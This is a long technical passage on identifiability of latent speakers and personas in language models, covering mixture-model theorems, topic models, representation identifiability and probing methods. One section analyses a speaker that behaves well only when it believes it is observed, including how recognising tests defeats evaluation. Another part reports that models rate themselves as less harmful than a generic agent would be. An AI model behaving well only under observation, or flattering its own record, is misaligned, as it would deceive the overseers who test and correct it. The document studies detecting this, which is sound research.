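A latent variable is identifiable if its different values give different distributions of observable data, so that we could tell them apart with enough data. Suppose we can't tell whether a person or a rule produced a set of answers. More answers may help, but not if the person and the rule would answer every question of that kind in the same way. In that case, the speaker isn't identifiable from answers to those questions.

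A model's hidden quantities are identifiable if you could work them out from the exact distribution of the data, which you would know if you had collected an infinite amount. Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2008) point out in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables* that this is not strictly a question about estimation.

We can ask whether a long enough text would reveal who wrote it, if we already know how every speaker writes. We can also ask whether a collection of texts without names would reveal what kinds of speaker exist and how common they are. Both questions matter for a language model, because it has to learn the population of speakers from mostly unlabelled text before it can infer a speaker from a prompt.

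### Why three sentences can do what two cannot

Suppose each document in a collection has one anonymous author, and we record only whether each sentence hedges. The table compares three populations that could have produced the collection.

| Chance that every sentence in a document hedges | Everyone hedges 30% of the time | 20% of authors hedge 70% of the time, the rest 20% | Half of authors hedge 50% of the time, the rest 10% |
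|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence per document | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| Two sentences | 0.090 | 0.130 | 0.130 |
| Three sentences | 0.027 | 0.075 | 0.063 |

If every document is one sentence long, all three populations look identical. With two sentences per document, we can rule out the population in which everyone is the same, but the other two still match on everything we could count. In both, 13% of documents have two hedged sentences, 34% have one and 53% have none. Collecting more two-sentence documents wouldn't separate them, but a few thousand three-sentence documents probably would.

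However long the documents are, the data don't determine which group is "speaker 1" and which is "speaker 2", so r speakers can be numbered in r! ways that all fit equally well. Statisticians call this label switching. It doesn't affect predictions, but it can distort averages over a sampler's draws if the numbering isn't matched first. With two speakers, if half of the draws use one numbering and half use the other, averaging them gives both groups the same hedging rate.

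The general result for three observations comes from the statistician Joseph Kruskal, who published it in the 1970s. Call each observation a view. A view could be a sentence, a passage or a whole document, as long as the views are independent once we know the speaker. For each view, write the r speakers' distributions as the rows of a matrix, and let I be the largest number such that every set of I rows is linearly independent. If the three views satisfy

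I₁ + I₂ + I₃ ≥ 2r + 2,

their joint distribution determines how common each speaker is and how each one writes, up to label switching. In the hedging example there are two speakers with different rates, so each I is 2, and 2 + 2 + 2 just reaches the required 6. Kruskal also noted that two views never give a unique answer when there are two or more speakers.

Allman and colleagues extended the theorem. If no speaker's distribution is a weighted sum of the others', three views are enough for any number of speakers. A single yes-or-no feature can't meet this condition for more than two speakers, but several features can be combined into one view. For r speakers, 2⌈log₂ r⌉ + 1 different yes-or-no features are enough, which is 21 features for 1,000 speakers. This version has exceptions, but speakers with randomly chosen rates have probability zero of being one. Having more independent frequencies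 than unknowns doesn't guarantee that the unknowns can be determined. Three speakers and four yes-or-no features give 15 independent frequencies and 14 unknowns, but there are infinitely many solutions.

They also covered hidden Markov models, which Xie and colleagues used to build their artificial documents. In these models, the hidden state can change at every token, much as the speaker changes during a conversation. If the vocabulary has at least as many tokens as there are hidden states, the distribution of three consecutive tokens is enough to identify the model, again with rare exceptions.

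Topic models are harder because each document mixes several topics. One approach uses moments, which here are the frequencies with which words occur together. *A Spectral Algorithm for Latent Dirichlet Allocation* (Anandkumar et al., 2012) proved that the frequencies of word triples determine the topics if the topics are linearly independent and we already know how strongly documents tend to mix them. *Learning Topic Models* (Arora, Ge and Moitra, 2012) needed only word pairs, but assumed that every topic has an anchor word that no other topic uses. The distribution of words that occur with any other word is then a weighted average of the distributions for the anchor words, and the weights show how that word divides among the topics.

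| Result | Main assumptions | What natural text does instead |
|---|---|---|
| Three views | Views are independent given the speaker, and we know the number of speakers | Passages share a subject and repeat each other's wording, and nobody knows how many speakers there are |
| Hidden Markov models | Each token depends only on the current state | Words depend on other words far back in the text |
| Triples of words | Words are independent given the document's topics | Word order matters, and a word used once tends to come back |
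| Anchor words | Some word belongs to one topic alone | Quotation and metaphor can put almost any word into any topic |

Independence is the assumption that matters most for speakers, and real text breaks it whenever a writer repeats a word such as "evacuate".

Long views avoid part of this problem, because the words inside a view may depend on each other in any way. We could cut a document into three passages and treat each as a view, but those passages share a subject, a format and an audience as well as a speaker, so the theorem would at best identify the combination of all four. Three documents by one person on unrelated subjects would be much better. However, we would have to know that the same person wrote all three, and we often can't tell that from web text.

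### Two speakers who differ on another subject

The rare exceptions in these theorems include speakers who write identically, and with speakers such cases may not be rare at all. Suppose Vera and Max write about gardening in exactly the same way, so that any passage on gardening is equally probable from either of them. They differ on whether to hand in a lost wallet. Vera would say yes with probability 0.9, and Max with probability 0.1. The prior odds are 19 to 1 in favour of Vera. After any amount of text x about gardening,

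p(Vera | x) / p(Max | x) = 19 × p(x | Vera) / p(x | Max) = 19 × 1.

The forecast that the writer would hand in the wallet is 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86, whether the predictor has read one sentence or a million. With partial pooling, a speaker's own text eventually outweighs the population, but that doesn't happen here because none of the text helps identify the writer. If the writer is Max, even the ideal predictor will stay wrong until the text turns to a subject that does.

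The forecast about the wallet therefore depends entirely on the prior, or in practice on how people who garden like this behave elsewhere in the training text. To learn that, a model needs documents in which the same person writes about both subjects. Suppose half of the gardeners in the training text use Latin plant names, and half of the people who discuss lost wallets would hand them in. If no document or author's name links the two subjects, the prior is unidentifiable, because the text is consistent both with every user of Latin names handing in a wallet and with none of them doing so. A network will still produce a forecast, but it will depend more on the network's architecture and training procedure than on any fact about gardeners.

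Two speakers are more often slightly different than exactly equal. Suppose Max is the real writer and each token favours him by 0.001 nats on average. A nat is a unit of log odds in natural logarithms, so a typical token is about 0.1% more likely if Max is writing than if Vera is. To overcome odds of 19 to 1, the evidence has to reach ln 19, or 2.94 nats, which takes about 2,900 tokens.

Luck also matters, because some texts contain more of Max's habits than others. If tokens are independent and each carries little evidence, the variance of the total evidence is about twice its mean. After 2,900 tokens the log odds are zero on average, with a standard deviation of 2.4, so nearly half of Max's texts would still point to Vera. The last column gives the length at which 95% of his texts would point to him.

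| Average evidence per token, in nats | Tokens needed to reach even odds on average | Tokens needed for 95% of texts to pass even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29 | 105 |
| 0.01 | 290 | 1,050 |
| 0.001 | 2,900 | 10,500 |
| 0 | No number is enough | No number is enough |

Only the last row shows a failure of identifiability, but the row above it is nearly as bad in practice if the context is a short conversation. Language models may also need more tokens than shown here, since Bigelow and colleagues found that the effect of evidence in the context grows less than linearly with the amount of evidence.

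### A speaker who only behaves well when observed

An honest speaker and one who behaves well only when observed are the same kind of pair as Vera and Max. They say the same things in every conversation that both would believe is observed, so reading thousands of these conversations, all showing good behavior, leaves the odds between them at the prior.

Text from situations where the speaker believes no one is watching would distinguish an honest speaker from a dishonest one. Suppose the dishonest speaker misbehaves in one in ten of these situations and the honest one never does. A single lapse then identifies the dishonest speaker. Each clean result multiplies the odds on honesty by only 1/0.9, or about 1.11, so it takes 44 clean results to multiply them by 100. If the dishonest speaker recognises 99% of tests and behaves well in those, each clean result multiplies the odds by only 1/0.999,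 and the same gain takes about 4,600 tests. If they recognise every test, no number of tests can tell the two apart. A tester whose tests are usually recognised gains more from making them harder to recognise than from running more of them.

Other evidence could help even if no one observes the speaker misbehaving. The two speakers may have different reasons for the same good conduct, so private notes or drafts that state those reasons could distinguish them when finished replies can't. People who behave well only for an audience may also flatter more, or ask more often who will read a reply. If so, ordinary text carries a little evidence, and the calculation with 0.001 nats applies. But this evidence depends on a correlation in the population, and this speaker may be an exception. When the speaker is a character that a language model expresses, researchers can also examine the network's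 internal activations, which readers of the text can't see.

The problem also affects what a model learns about its own default speaker, because a narrow set of fine-tuning examples can fit several speakers equally well.

### When an author looks like a topic

Vera and Max are hard to separate because they write about the same thing. But if each author kept to a different subject, a word that marks the subject would also mark the author, and a reader couldn't tell from the text whether the subject or the author explains its use.

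Thompson and Mimno (2018), in *Authorless Topic Models*, fitted LDA to 1,206 science fiction novels by 245 authors, and separately to about 52,000 opinions from the supreme courts of the 50 US states. Between 30% and 50% of the topics were closely tied to particular authors or courts. Using more topics didn't reduce the share.

Some of these topics are obvious, such as one that consists almost entirely of names from Anne McCaffrey's dragon novels. Others are easier to misread. One that comes mostly from Isaac Asimov looks like a general topic about artificial intelligence because its leading words include "robot", "robots" and "human", but it also contains "susan" and "calvin", the name of one of his characters. Another, which belongs largely to Ray Bradbury, has ordinary words such as "old", "night", "town" and "wind", and may be closer to a style than to a subject.

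Thompson and Mimno used three measures because each can miss something:

- **Author entropy** is high when a topic's words are spread evenly over many authors.
- **Minus major author** removes the author who uses the topic most and measures how much its word distribution changes.
- **Balanced authors** gives every author equal weight and measures the change again.

A topic made up of character names from several unrelated series scores well on entropy because many authors contribute to it, but badly on the other two measures because each author contributes different names.

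Their remedy is to delete some occurrences of the words that an author overuses before giving the text to the model. For each word, they fit a gamma distribution to the rates at which different authors use it, and set a cutoff that an author should exceed only 5% of the time. If an author's rate f is above the cutoff f\*, they delete each occurrence with probability 1 − f\*/f. For example, if an author uses "desert" 8 times per thousand words and the cutoff is 2, they delete about three quarters of the occurrences. The word still appears in the author's books, but no more often than in those of other heavy users.

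With this treatment, far more topics spread across many authors, and the topics were as coherent as before or more so. A general robot topic appeared that drew on Asimov, Stanisław Lem and Philip K. Dick, among others, as did a topic about magic and witchcraft that the untreated model had missed. However, one topic about robots and laws still came mostly from Asimov. Deleting the same words after fitting the model had little effect, and one author still dominated more than a fifth of the topics.

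The method works because it adds the authors' names, which the text alone lacks. It also needs authors whose subjects overlap. If only Asimov had written about robots, thinning could not have separated the subject from the author. To isolate the author instead, one could thin the words that are unusually common in each subject, or compare the same people's writing across subjects. This would be a useful check on Desai and colleagues' results, because a model that identifies a peer reviewer may be recognising the reviewer's speciality as much as their way of writing.

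### How ambiguous is a prompt?

A recent theory turns identifiability into a number for each prompt. Jiao, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Prompt in Large Language Models*, suppose that a hidden task θ generates each document. For the prompt "Albert Einstein was", the task might be to give a nationality, a profession or a character trait, so "German", "a physicist" and "wise" are all reasonable continuations. They define the ambiguity of a prompt x as

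A(x) = 1 − p(θₓ | x),

where θₓ is the most probable task given the prompt. The same definition works for speakers. In the forum post, the probability of the physicist after "evacuate" was 0.80, so the ambiguity is 0.20.

Jiao and colleagues prove that a model's forecast differs from the forecast for θₓ alone by at most A(x) plus the error left over from pretraining. In the forum post, the forecast of "neither" was 0.74, compared with 0.90 for a known physicist. The difference of 0.16 is within the limit of 0.20.

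They then add m examples of the same task to the prompt. Apart from the pretraining error and a small term for the influence of earlier examples on later ones, the limit becomes

(c · ε · e^(2nφ))ᵐ · A(x).

Here c is the largest ratio between the prior probabilities of any two tasks, and ε measures how ambiguous the examples are when read one at a time. φ is the most that text before a separator can change the log probability of a token after it, and n is the maximum context length. The limit shrinks exponentially as examples accumulate if the quantity in brackets is below 1, but the theorem gives no guarantee if it is above 1.

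For Vera and Max, with φ = 0, each gardening passage has an ambiguity of 0.05. The definition of ε then gives 0.055, and multiplying by c = 19 gives 1.05, so the limit doesn't shrink. This is correct because gardening passages don't indicate which of the two wrote them.

But low ambiguity does not mean that the prompt has identified the right speaker. The ambiguity of Max's gardening text is only 0.05, because the posterior gives Vera a high probability of having written it. The theorem compares the model's forecast with the forecast for the *most probable* task, and it assumes that every example points to that task. An unusual speaker violates this assumption until the evidence has overcome the prior. As that happens, the ambiguity has to rise before it falls. In the forum post, it was 0.20 before the word "evacuate", when the layperson was the most probable speaker, and 0.20 afterwards,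 when the physicist was. A clue of intermediate strength would have left it at 0.50. Jiao and colleagues do prove that further text never increases ambiguity on average, if the text comes from the ideal predictor's distribution.

They show that when each worked example includes its reasoning steps, and any two candidate tasks differ in at least K of those steps, the exponent m becomes mK. This suggests by analogy that two speakers who reach the same conclusions for different reasons should be much easier to tell apart once they explain their reasoning.

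The theory improves on Xie and colleagues' by proving a limit on the pretraining error instead of assuming it is zero, but the limit is far too loose to apply to a real model. Its main term is proportional to Vⁿ⁺² divided by the fourth root of the number of training tokens, where V is the vocabulary size and n is the context length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 and a context of only ten tokens, Vⁿ⁺² is about 10⁵⁶. The proof also requires every possible continuation of every context to have a probability above some fixed minimum. Since φ is multiplied by the context length, even a slight influence of one example on the next becomes a problem in a long prompt, as it would in natural text.

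### What next-token prediction determines inside a network

Identifiability also applies to a network's internal representations. Here it means asking whether two models that make identical predictions must represent a text in the same way. The main theorem covers only the last step of the computation. By then, the model has turned the context x into a vector f(x), called the embedding. Each possible next token y has a fixed vector g(y), called the unembedding, and the probability of y is proportional to exp(f(x) · g(y)).

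The two models need not have equal vectors. If we multiply every f(x) by an invertible matrix and every g(y) by the inverse of its transpose, all the dot products stay the same, and so do the predictions. The theorem says that, under one condition, this is the only freedom left, apart from shifting all the unembeddings by the same amount. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, restate it and give a proof, which is short. Suppose two models with d-dimensional embeddings give every token the same probability in every context. Choose a reference token y₀ and d other tokens, and let L be the matrix whose columns are g(yᵢ) − g(y₀). The log ratios of the tokens' probabilities are equal in both models, so

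Lᵀ f(x) = L′ᵀ f′(x), and therefore f(x) = (Lᵀ)⁻¹ L′ᵀ f′(x).

The same matrix works for every context. The diversity condition requires that the embeddings and the differences between unembeddings each span the whole space, so that we can choose tokens that make L invertible. This is easy to meet when the vocabulary is much larger than d. GPT-2, for example, has about 50,000 tokens and on the order of a thousand embedding dimensions.

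An invertible linear map can change lengths and angles, so predictions alone don't determine how far apart two speakers' texts are in a model's embeddings. But if a flat boundary separates the texts in one model's embeddings, a flat boundary also separates them in the embeddings of any model related to it by such a map.

In *All or None*, Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024) drop the diversity condition and allow the two models to have different numbers of dimensions. The embeddings of models with the same predictions then match, up to an invertible linear map, on the subspaces that affect the predictions, but can differ in any way outside them. Suppose we append the question "Is the text written in English?" and find that the log odds of "yes" against "no" are a linear function of the embedding before the question. If this linear property depends only on the subspaces that affect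 the predictions, either all models with the same predictions have it or none do, hence the paper's title. If it depends on anything outside those subspaces, some models may have it and others not. One could ask "Is the writer a physicist?" in the same way.

Steering vectors have a similar ambiguity, because adding a direction that doesn't affect later layers gives a different vector with the same effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) tested this on two small models in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* and found that random additions to a vector barely changed the output. In one case, two sentiment vectors that pointed in largely opposite directions gave similar results, possibly because neither had much effect.

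These theorems require *equal* predictions, which two separately trained models never have. Nielsen and colleagues showed in 2025 that nearly equal predictions are not enough, if we measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the quantity that training on log loss reduces. They construct two models whose embeddings form the same clusters in different arrangements, so that no linear map takes one to the other. As they lengthen the unembeddings, both models become nearly certain of the same next token and the divergence between them goes to zero, but the embeddings stay as different as before. The models still rank the improbable tokens differently, but this hardly affects log loss because those tokens almost never occur.

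A follow-up, *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026), replaces the divergence with a measure that does register them. This measure, the logit distance, is the squared difference between the two models' logits, the scores that a model converts into probabilities. The paper proves that when this distance is small enough, the embeddings are close to linearly related. A small divergence also limits the logit distance, but the limit is the divergence multiplied by 4(log τ)²/τ, where τ is the smallest probability that either model gives to any token. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, τ can't exceed 1/50,000, so the factor is at least 23 million.

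The difference shows up in distillation, training a student model to imitate a teacher. On a set of images with labelled attributes, a student that matched the teacher's logits kept the attributes linearly separable, while one trained on the divergence largely lost that separability. These were image classifiers, but two language models with nearly the same log loss may likewise represent speakers quite differently, especially where the differences involve words to which both models assign low probability.

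Another group of results connects the embedding to the hidden variables behind the text. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, assume that discrete latent concepts c generate both the context and the next token, and derive

f(x) ≈ A · [log p(c | x)] + b.

The bracket contains the log posterior probability of every possible combination of concepts, A is a matrix, and b is a constant vector. If "speaker" were one of these concepts, the log odds from the forum post would enter the embedding linearly. The same linearity is assumed in the steering term of the belief-dynamics formula. *Concept Component Analysis* (2026) gives a similar theorem.

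The approximation holds only when the context and the next token together leave almost no doubt about the concepts. In the Vera and Max example, 5% doubt about the speaker remains however much they write about gardening. The theorem is therefore least reliable when the speaker is uncertain, which is when a reader would most want to use it. The matrix A is also not guaranteed to be invertible. There are far more combinations of speaker, subject and tone than embedding dimensions, so the embedding can't preserve every posterior probability separately.

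The example of the gardeners also shows why the final embedding may be a poor place to look for the speaker. If one prompt begins "By Vera" and another "By Max", and the same passage about gardening follows, the next word has the same distribution in both. In a perfect predictor that meets the diversity condition, the two final embeddings must therefore be identical. The name will still matter for prediction if the passage later turns to a lost wallet. A Transformer can recover it then by attending to activations at earlier tokens and in earlier layers, but the identifiability theorems do not cover those activations.

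## Reading the inferred speaker off the model

A speaker's name can be missing from the final embedding but still present in activations at earlier tokens and in earlier layers. Researchers therefore examine those activations, as well as the text the model writes, to find out which speaker it has inferred. They use four main methods.

| Method | What researchers do | What it can show | How it can mislead |
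|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | Ask the model who it is, how it would behave, or whether it wrote a text | Which answer the context makes likely | The answer may describe chat models in general, and the question itself changes the activations |
| Linear probe | Find a weighted sum of activations that separates texts with different labels | That the activations contain information about the label | The probe may detect something that merely accompanies the label, or information the network doesn't use |
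| Task vectors | Average the activations for each known task or speaker, then describe a new activation as a mixture of these averages | How far the network leans toward each candidate | The weights sum to one even if none of the candidates fits |
| Sparse autoencoder | Learn a large set of directions, without labels, that can rebuild any activation from a few of them | Components that several speakers share | Researchers have to interpret each component, and a different autoencoder may divide them differently |

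### Asking the model about itself

Asking a model who it is may reveal little beyond what the context suggests. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), researchers asked models which AI they were, and Google's gemini-2.0-flash gave confused answers. When the researchers told models that they were Claude, those that accepted this false identity more confidently also favoured Claude more. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) describes a chat model that gave three incompatible accounts of itself, depending on the framing. Asked directly whether it was conscious, it said no in 23 of 25 runs, but it would also write as a fictional AI or produce a diary that read like a person's. On this view, "I" refers to whatever speaker the context makes likely, so a model's answer about itself is some evidence about the inferred speaker but very little about the network.

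Researchers can check a model's answers about its behaviour by measuring that behaviour. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) measured what 12 models did in nine evaluations and asked the models to predict the results. One evaluation measures, for each academic subject, how often the model gives in when a user disputes a correct answer. The table shows the average correlation between predicted and measured rates.

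| Whose behaviour the question is about | Model sees only a description | Model sees the exact test questions |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| Capable AI agents in general | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, averaged | 0.10 | 0.35 |

A model's answers about itself predict its behaviour no better than its answers about AI agents in general. This looks like complete pooling, because the answers describe what assistants tend to do and add almost nothing about the model itself. Such answers work fairly well when models behave alike, as in the tests of how well models answer questions, where only about 4% of the reliable variation was specific to one model. In some tests of agents that follow company policies, nearly all of the reliable variation was model-specific, so the population average was little help.

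The one consistent effect of asking about "you" was to make the answers more flattering. Models estimated their own rates of harmful behaviour to be about 15 percentage points lower than a generic agent's. Giving them a record of their past behaviour raised the correlation to 0.19, but a different model that read the same record reached 0.28. Larger models were better at predicting assistants in general, but no better at predicting what was distinctive about themselves.

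### Asking whether the model wrote a text

G. (2026), in *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, tested whether a model can tell who wrote a text when the right answer is known. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct wrote one-sentence summaries of 30 news articles as each of 22 personas, from a librarian to a dragon. G. then showed the summaries to the model while it played each persona, and again while it was the plain Assistant, and recorded the probability it gave to "Me" rather than "Someone else" as the author.

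As the Assistant, the model gave "Me" a probability of 0.85 to 0.88 for its own summaries and near zero for human-written and famous texts. But the probability was about as high for summaries by the base model, so "Me" seems to mean that the Assistant could have written the text, not that it did. For text by the other personas, the probability the Assistant gave "Me" ranged from 0.89 for the librarian to 0.05 for the pirate.

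The model usually recognised a persona's text when it was playing that persona, with an average probability of 0.78. Between different personas, the answers could be very lopsided.

| Persona the model was playing | Persona that wrote the summaries | Probability of "Me" |
|---|---|---|
| Pirate | Dragon | 0.97 |
| Dragon | Pirate | 0.30 |
| Dragon | Poet | 0.96 |
| Poet | Dragon | 0.18 |

Similarity alone can't explain this, because it is the same in both directions. G. measured the model's entropy, its average uncertainty about the next token, as it read each summary in the persona and as the Assistant. For the most distinctive personas, the reduction in entropy from the Assistant to the persona predicted the answers best. The larger the reduction, the more likely the model was to answer "Me". Suppose the dragon's summaries have an entropy of 2.0 nats per token for the Assistant and 1.4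 for the pirate, while the pirate's have 1.8 for the Assistant and 1.7 for the dragon. The reduction is then 0.6 nats per token when the pirate reads the dragon's summaries, but only 0.1 when the dragon reads the pirate's.

G. speculates that the model is comparing two hypotheses, as in the forum post, with the Assistant as the only rival to the current persona. The proposed reason for the Assistant's role is that every persona can be described as an offset from it, but the same is true of any other persona. Better evidence comes from replacing the Assistant in the comparison with each of the other personas. The Assistant was among the three best references out of 23 for seven of the eight most distinctive personas, but ranked 15th or lower for personas close to it. All of this evidence is correlational, and when G. predicted the answers of a persona left out of the fit, the correlation was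 only 0.47.

Researchers can also test whether a model recognizes its own text without asking it. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, gave five chat models answers to the same questions, some their own and some by the other models. Each model had the lowest entropy when reading its own answers. The effect was nearly absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and in base models, so post-training seems to produce it. When asked, chat models could also tell whether someone else had written the start of their reply, but this answer depended on a different mechanism from the change in entropy, so the two methods can both succeed while measuring different things.

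### What a linear probe detects

A linear probe assigns an activation vector h the score w · h + b. A positive score means one label and a negative score means the other. A simple choice for w is the average activation for texts with the first label minus the average for texts with the second. Andreas used a linear probe to recover the type of author in the toy encyclopedia.

High accuracy doesn't show what a probe has detected. In ordinary chat data, for example, a user's words sit between user tags but are also more likely to be questions, so a probe trained to recognise users might only recognise questions. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) avoids this problem by placing each passage of web text inside five different pairs of tags, for system instructions, the user, the model's reasoning, the Assistant's reply and the output of a tool. The wording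 is identical in all five versions, so a probe can only learn the effect of the tags. When applied to other text, these probes show that the role a network perceives can differ from the role the tags assign.

The same design would suit Vera and Max. Researchers could put "By Vera" or "By Max" above the same gardening passages and train a probe to predict the name from the activations several sentences later. If the probe worked on new passages, it would have found a trace of the name rather than a difference in style.

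A probe can also find information that has no effect on the output. G. and Lindsey found directions in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct that track its entropy on its own text. The information was easy to decode, but moving the activations along these directions barely changed the entropy. Researchers have to intervene on the activations to show that a network uses what a probe has found.

The timing of the measurement also matters. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) trained probes for four states, such as happy versus sad, in eight chat models. At every turn of 800 conversations, they compared the probes' scores with the model's answer, from 0 to 9, to a request such as "rate how happy you are right now." Asking for this rating moved the probe's score by a median of 3.1 standard deviations from its value after the user's actual next message. Asking about the length of the last reply moved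 it just as far.

The ratings were only weakly related to the model's state before the question. Where the probe and the rating were significantly related, the probe's score before the question explained 2.0% of the variance in the rating on average, and its score after the question explained 13.6%. Steering along a probe's direction changed the rating by about 1 to 2 points, so the models do use the direction to answer. But a rating was most closely related to its own probe in only 9 of 32 cases, so it is a poor measure of any particular state. To learn which speaker a network has inferred, it is therefore better to record the activations before asking anything.

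### Speakers as points and beliefs as averages

A probe measures one distinction at a time, whereas task vectors can show how a network distributes probability among several candidates. Yan, Yang and Zhong give a precise account of them in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*. They trained small Transformers on artificial data so that they could calculate the exact posterior. The data were rolls of biased dice, regression problems, and Markov chains, which are sequences in which each symbol depends only on the one before. In the basic experiments, each sequence comes from one of three tasks, such as three dice with different biases.

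Let hₜ be the activations in one layer at token t. The task vector for task k is the average activation late in sequences from that task, minus the average over all tasks:

θₖ = E[hₜ | task k] − E[hₜ], for large t.

Subtracting the overall average centres the vectors, so they sum to zero. Earlier in a sequence, when the task is still uncertain, Yan and colleagues propose that

hₜ ≈ μₜ + Σₖ βₜₖ θₖ + ν(sₜ).

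Here μₜ is the average activation at that position and ν(sₜ) depends only on the current token. The weights βₜₖ are never negative, sum to one, and should approximate the posterior probability of each task. Suppose the physicist in the forum post is at +1 on a line and the layperson is at −1. The network's state would be at 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 before the word "evacuate" and at 0.8 − 0.2 = +0.6 after it.

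The weights followed the posterior closely in all three kinds of data. In a middle layer of the Markov chain network, they explained 98% of the variance in the posterior, but only 16% when Yan and colleagues replaced the task vectors with random vectors of the same length. The researchers could also find the task vectors without labels, by grouping similar activations after accounting for the current token. The formula fitted less well in the last layers, where the activations mostly encode the prediction for the next token.

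Yan and colleagues then overwrote the weights to test whether the network uses them. They replaced the part of each activation that lies in the plane spanned by the three task vectors with a random mixture of those vectors. If the network uses the weights, its forecast should move toward the ideal forecast for the new mixture. The divergence from that forecast fell from 0.11 to 0.03 in the dice network and from 0.23 to 0.06 in the Markov chain network. In regression, the error fell from 2.8 to 1.1.

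In one variation on the Markov chain experiment, swapping two of the task vectors within the same plane left the divergence at 0.14, so the positions of the individual points matter, not just the plane. In another, moving the activation all the way to the most probable task left the divergence at 0.09, so the network seems to blend the tasks instead of choosing one.

Yan and colleagues also prove that two more layers would be enough to turn such activations into the ideal forecast. The first layer mixes the tasks' forecasts using the weights, and the second takes logarithms, which the output step requires. This result could fit with Liu and colleagues' theorem, in which the final embedding depends on log probabilities, if a network holds probabilities in its middle layers and converts them to logarithms near the end. But the proof requires at least as many activation dimensions as tasks and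 tokens combined. This requirement is easy to meet with six tokens and 128 dimensions, but a language model has many more tokens than dimensions.

If the middle layers of a chat model also hold probabilities, a fixed steering push would add a fixed amount to the probability, rather than to the log odds as in the belief-dynamics formula. Raising the probability from 0.01 to 0.11 adds 2.5 to the log odds, while raising it from 0.50 to 0.60 adds only 0.4. Steering a chat model along persona vectors would help show which description is better, but Yan and colleagues have not yet done this.

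### New tasks use different directions

To see whether networks represent familiar and new tasks differently, Yan and colleagues trained additional networks on three main tasks, which supplied 90% of the sequences, and up to 1,024 minor tasks, which supplied the other 10%. They then tested the networks on tasks absent from the training data.

Activations for new tasks stayed close to the plane of the three main task vectors when there were few minor tasks, but moved nearly at right angles to it when there were many. The plane might not be enough because a six-sided die can be biased in five independent ways, and a plane has only two dimensions.

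Random directions in a high-dimensional space are also nearly at right angles, so the angle alone is weak evidence. Yan and colleagues therefore suppressed each set of directions and measured how much of the benefit of context the network lost. A loss above 100% means the network did worse than with no context.

| Data | Task vectors suppressed: loss on main tasks | Task vectors suppressed: loss on new tasks | Other directions suppressed: loss on main tasks | Other directions suppressed: loss on new tasks |
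|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | 211% | 12% | 4% | 96% |
| Markov chains | 132% | 13% | 2% | 100% |
| Regression | 84% | −1% | 3% | 85% |

Suppressing random directions reduced performance by only 2 to 3%. The directions that matter for new tasks hold running statistics of the context, such as how often each face of the die has come up. The networks thus contain both the memorizing and generalizing predictors that Wurgaft and colleagues described, in largely separate directions. Which one develops for the minor tasks depends on how much data each of those tasks has. When Yan and colleagues kept that amount fixed, the networks still memorized with 256 minor tasks.

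The weights on known personas must sum to one even for a writer who resembles none of them, so researchers should also check how much of the activation the task vectors explain. If they explain very little, the weights are uninformative.

### A case where task vectors fail

Task vectors depend on the network compressing the context into a short summary of which task it is in. Yan and colleagues built a language where this does not happen. Each task is a string of 20 balanced brackets, whose characters appear one at a time among random digits. To predict a closing bracket, the network may have to match it with one opened much earlier.

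At those positions, the task and the last three brackets together explained almost none of the variation in the activations. The number of brackets still open explained 16 to 42% of it, and the whole sequence of brackets so far explained about 97%. The network had stored the history itself, so averaging its activations for each task would not give a useful summary. The method still worked on Markov chains in which each symbol depended on the previous ten.

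It is unclear which of these cases is closer to ordinary language. A writer's formality may be easy to summarise, but what a character in a novel knows can depend on one conversation many chapters earlier. Representing that character as a single point would probably leave out much of the information the network would use to predict their next line.

### Task vectors for personas

Pretrained language models show similar patterns on simple tasks. Yan and colleagues gave 12 models examples of word tasks, such as translating from English to French or turning a verb into the past tense. After one example, the largest weight was on the right task out of five about as often as expected by chance. After four examples, it was on the right task at least 97% of the time.

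They also tried the method on personas in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They built task vectors for psychopathy, interest in science and agreeableness from contexts with 128 statements each. They then gave the model different statements by the psychopathic persona and read the activations just before it would write another.

| Number of statements | 0 | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
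| Weight on psychopathy | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| Share of variation explained by the three vectors | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.72 |

The rise from 1/3 to 0.95 is weaker evidence of a growing belief than it looks, because both ends follow largely from the method. With no statements, the prompts for the three personas are identical, so each weight must be 1/3. The vectors come from contexts of 128 statements, so another context of that length should end up close to one of them. The values in between are more informative, but there the three vectors explain little of the activation. Yan and colleagues call this evidence qualitative, since nobody knows the true posterior over personas in a pretrained model.

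Another of their experiments suggests that the weights may not be a posterior over single personas. They filled contexts with 32 statements, some by the psychopathic persona and the rest by the one interested in science, and found that the weight on psychopathy rose almost in a straight line with its share of the statements. Suppose each statement is twice as likely from its own persona as from the other. With 24 psychopathic statements and 8 scientific ones, the odds in favor of the psychopathic persona would be 2¹⁶, or about 65,000 to 1, so the posterior would be almost exactly 1. A straight line would put the weight only about three quarters of the way from its lowest value to its highest, which is more like an estimate of an author's mixture of topics, θ, in the author-topic model. The network may be representing one person with both sets of traits.

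The weights do agree with behaviour in one respect. On the yes-or-no questions from the belief-dynamics experiments, Yan and colleagues found a correlation of 0.92 between the weight on the persona and the log odds of the persona's answer. But both rise with the number of examples, which makes a high correlation easier to get.

### Features that speakers share

Task vectors treat each speaker as a single point, which hides anything two speakers have in common. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that breaks activations into smaller parts. It learns tens of thousands of directions and rebuilds each activation by adding up a few of them. Researchers call each direction, together with how strongly it is active, a feature. They find out what a feature does by looking at when it is active and by steering with it.

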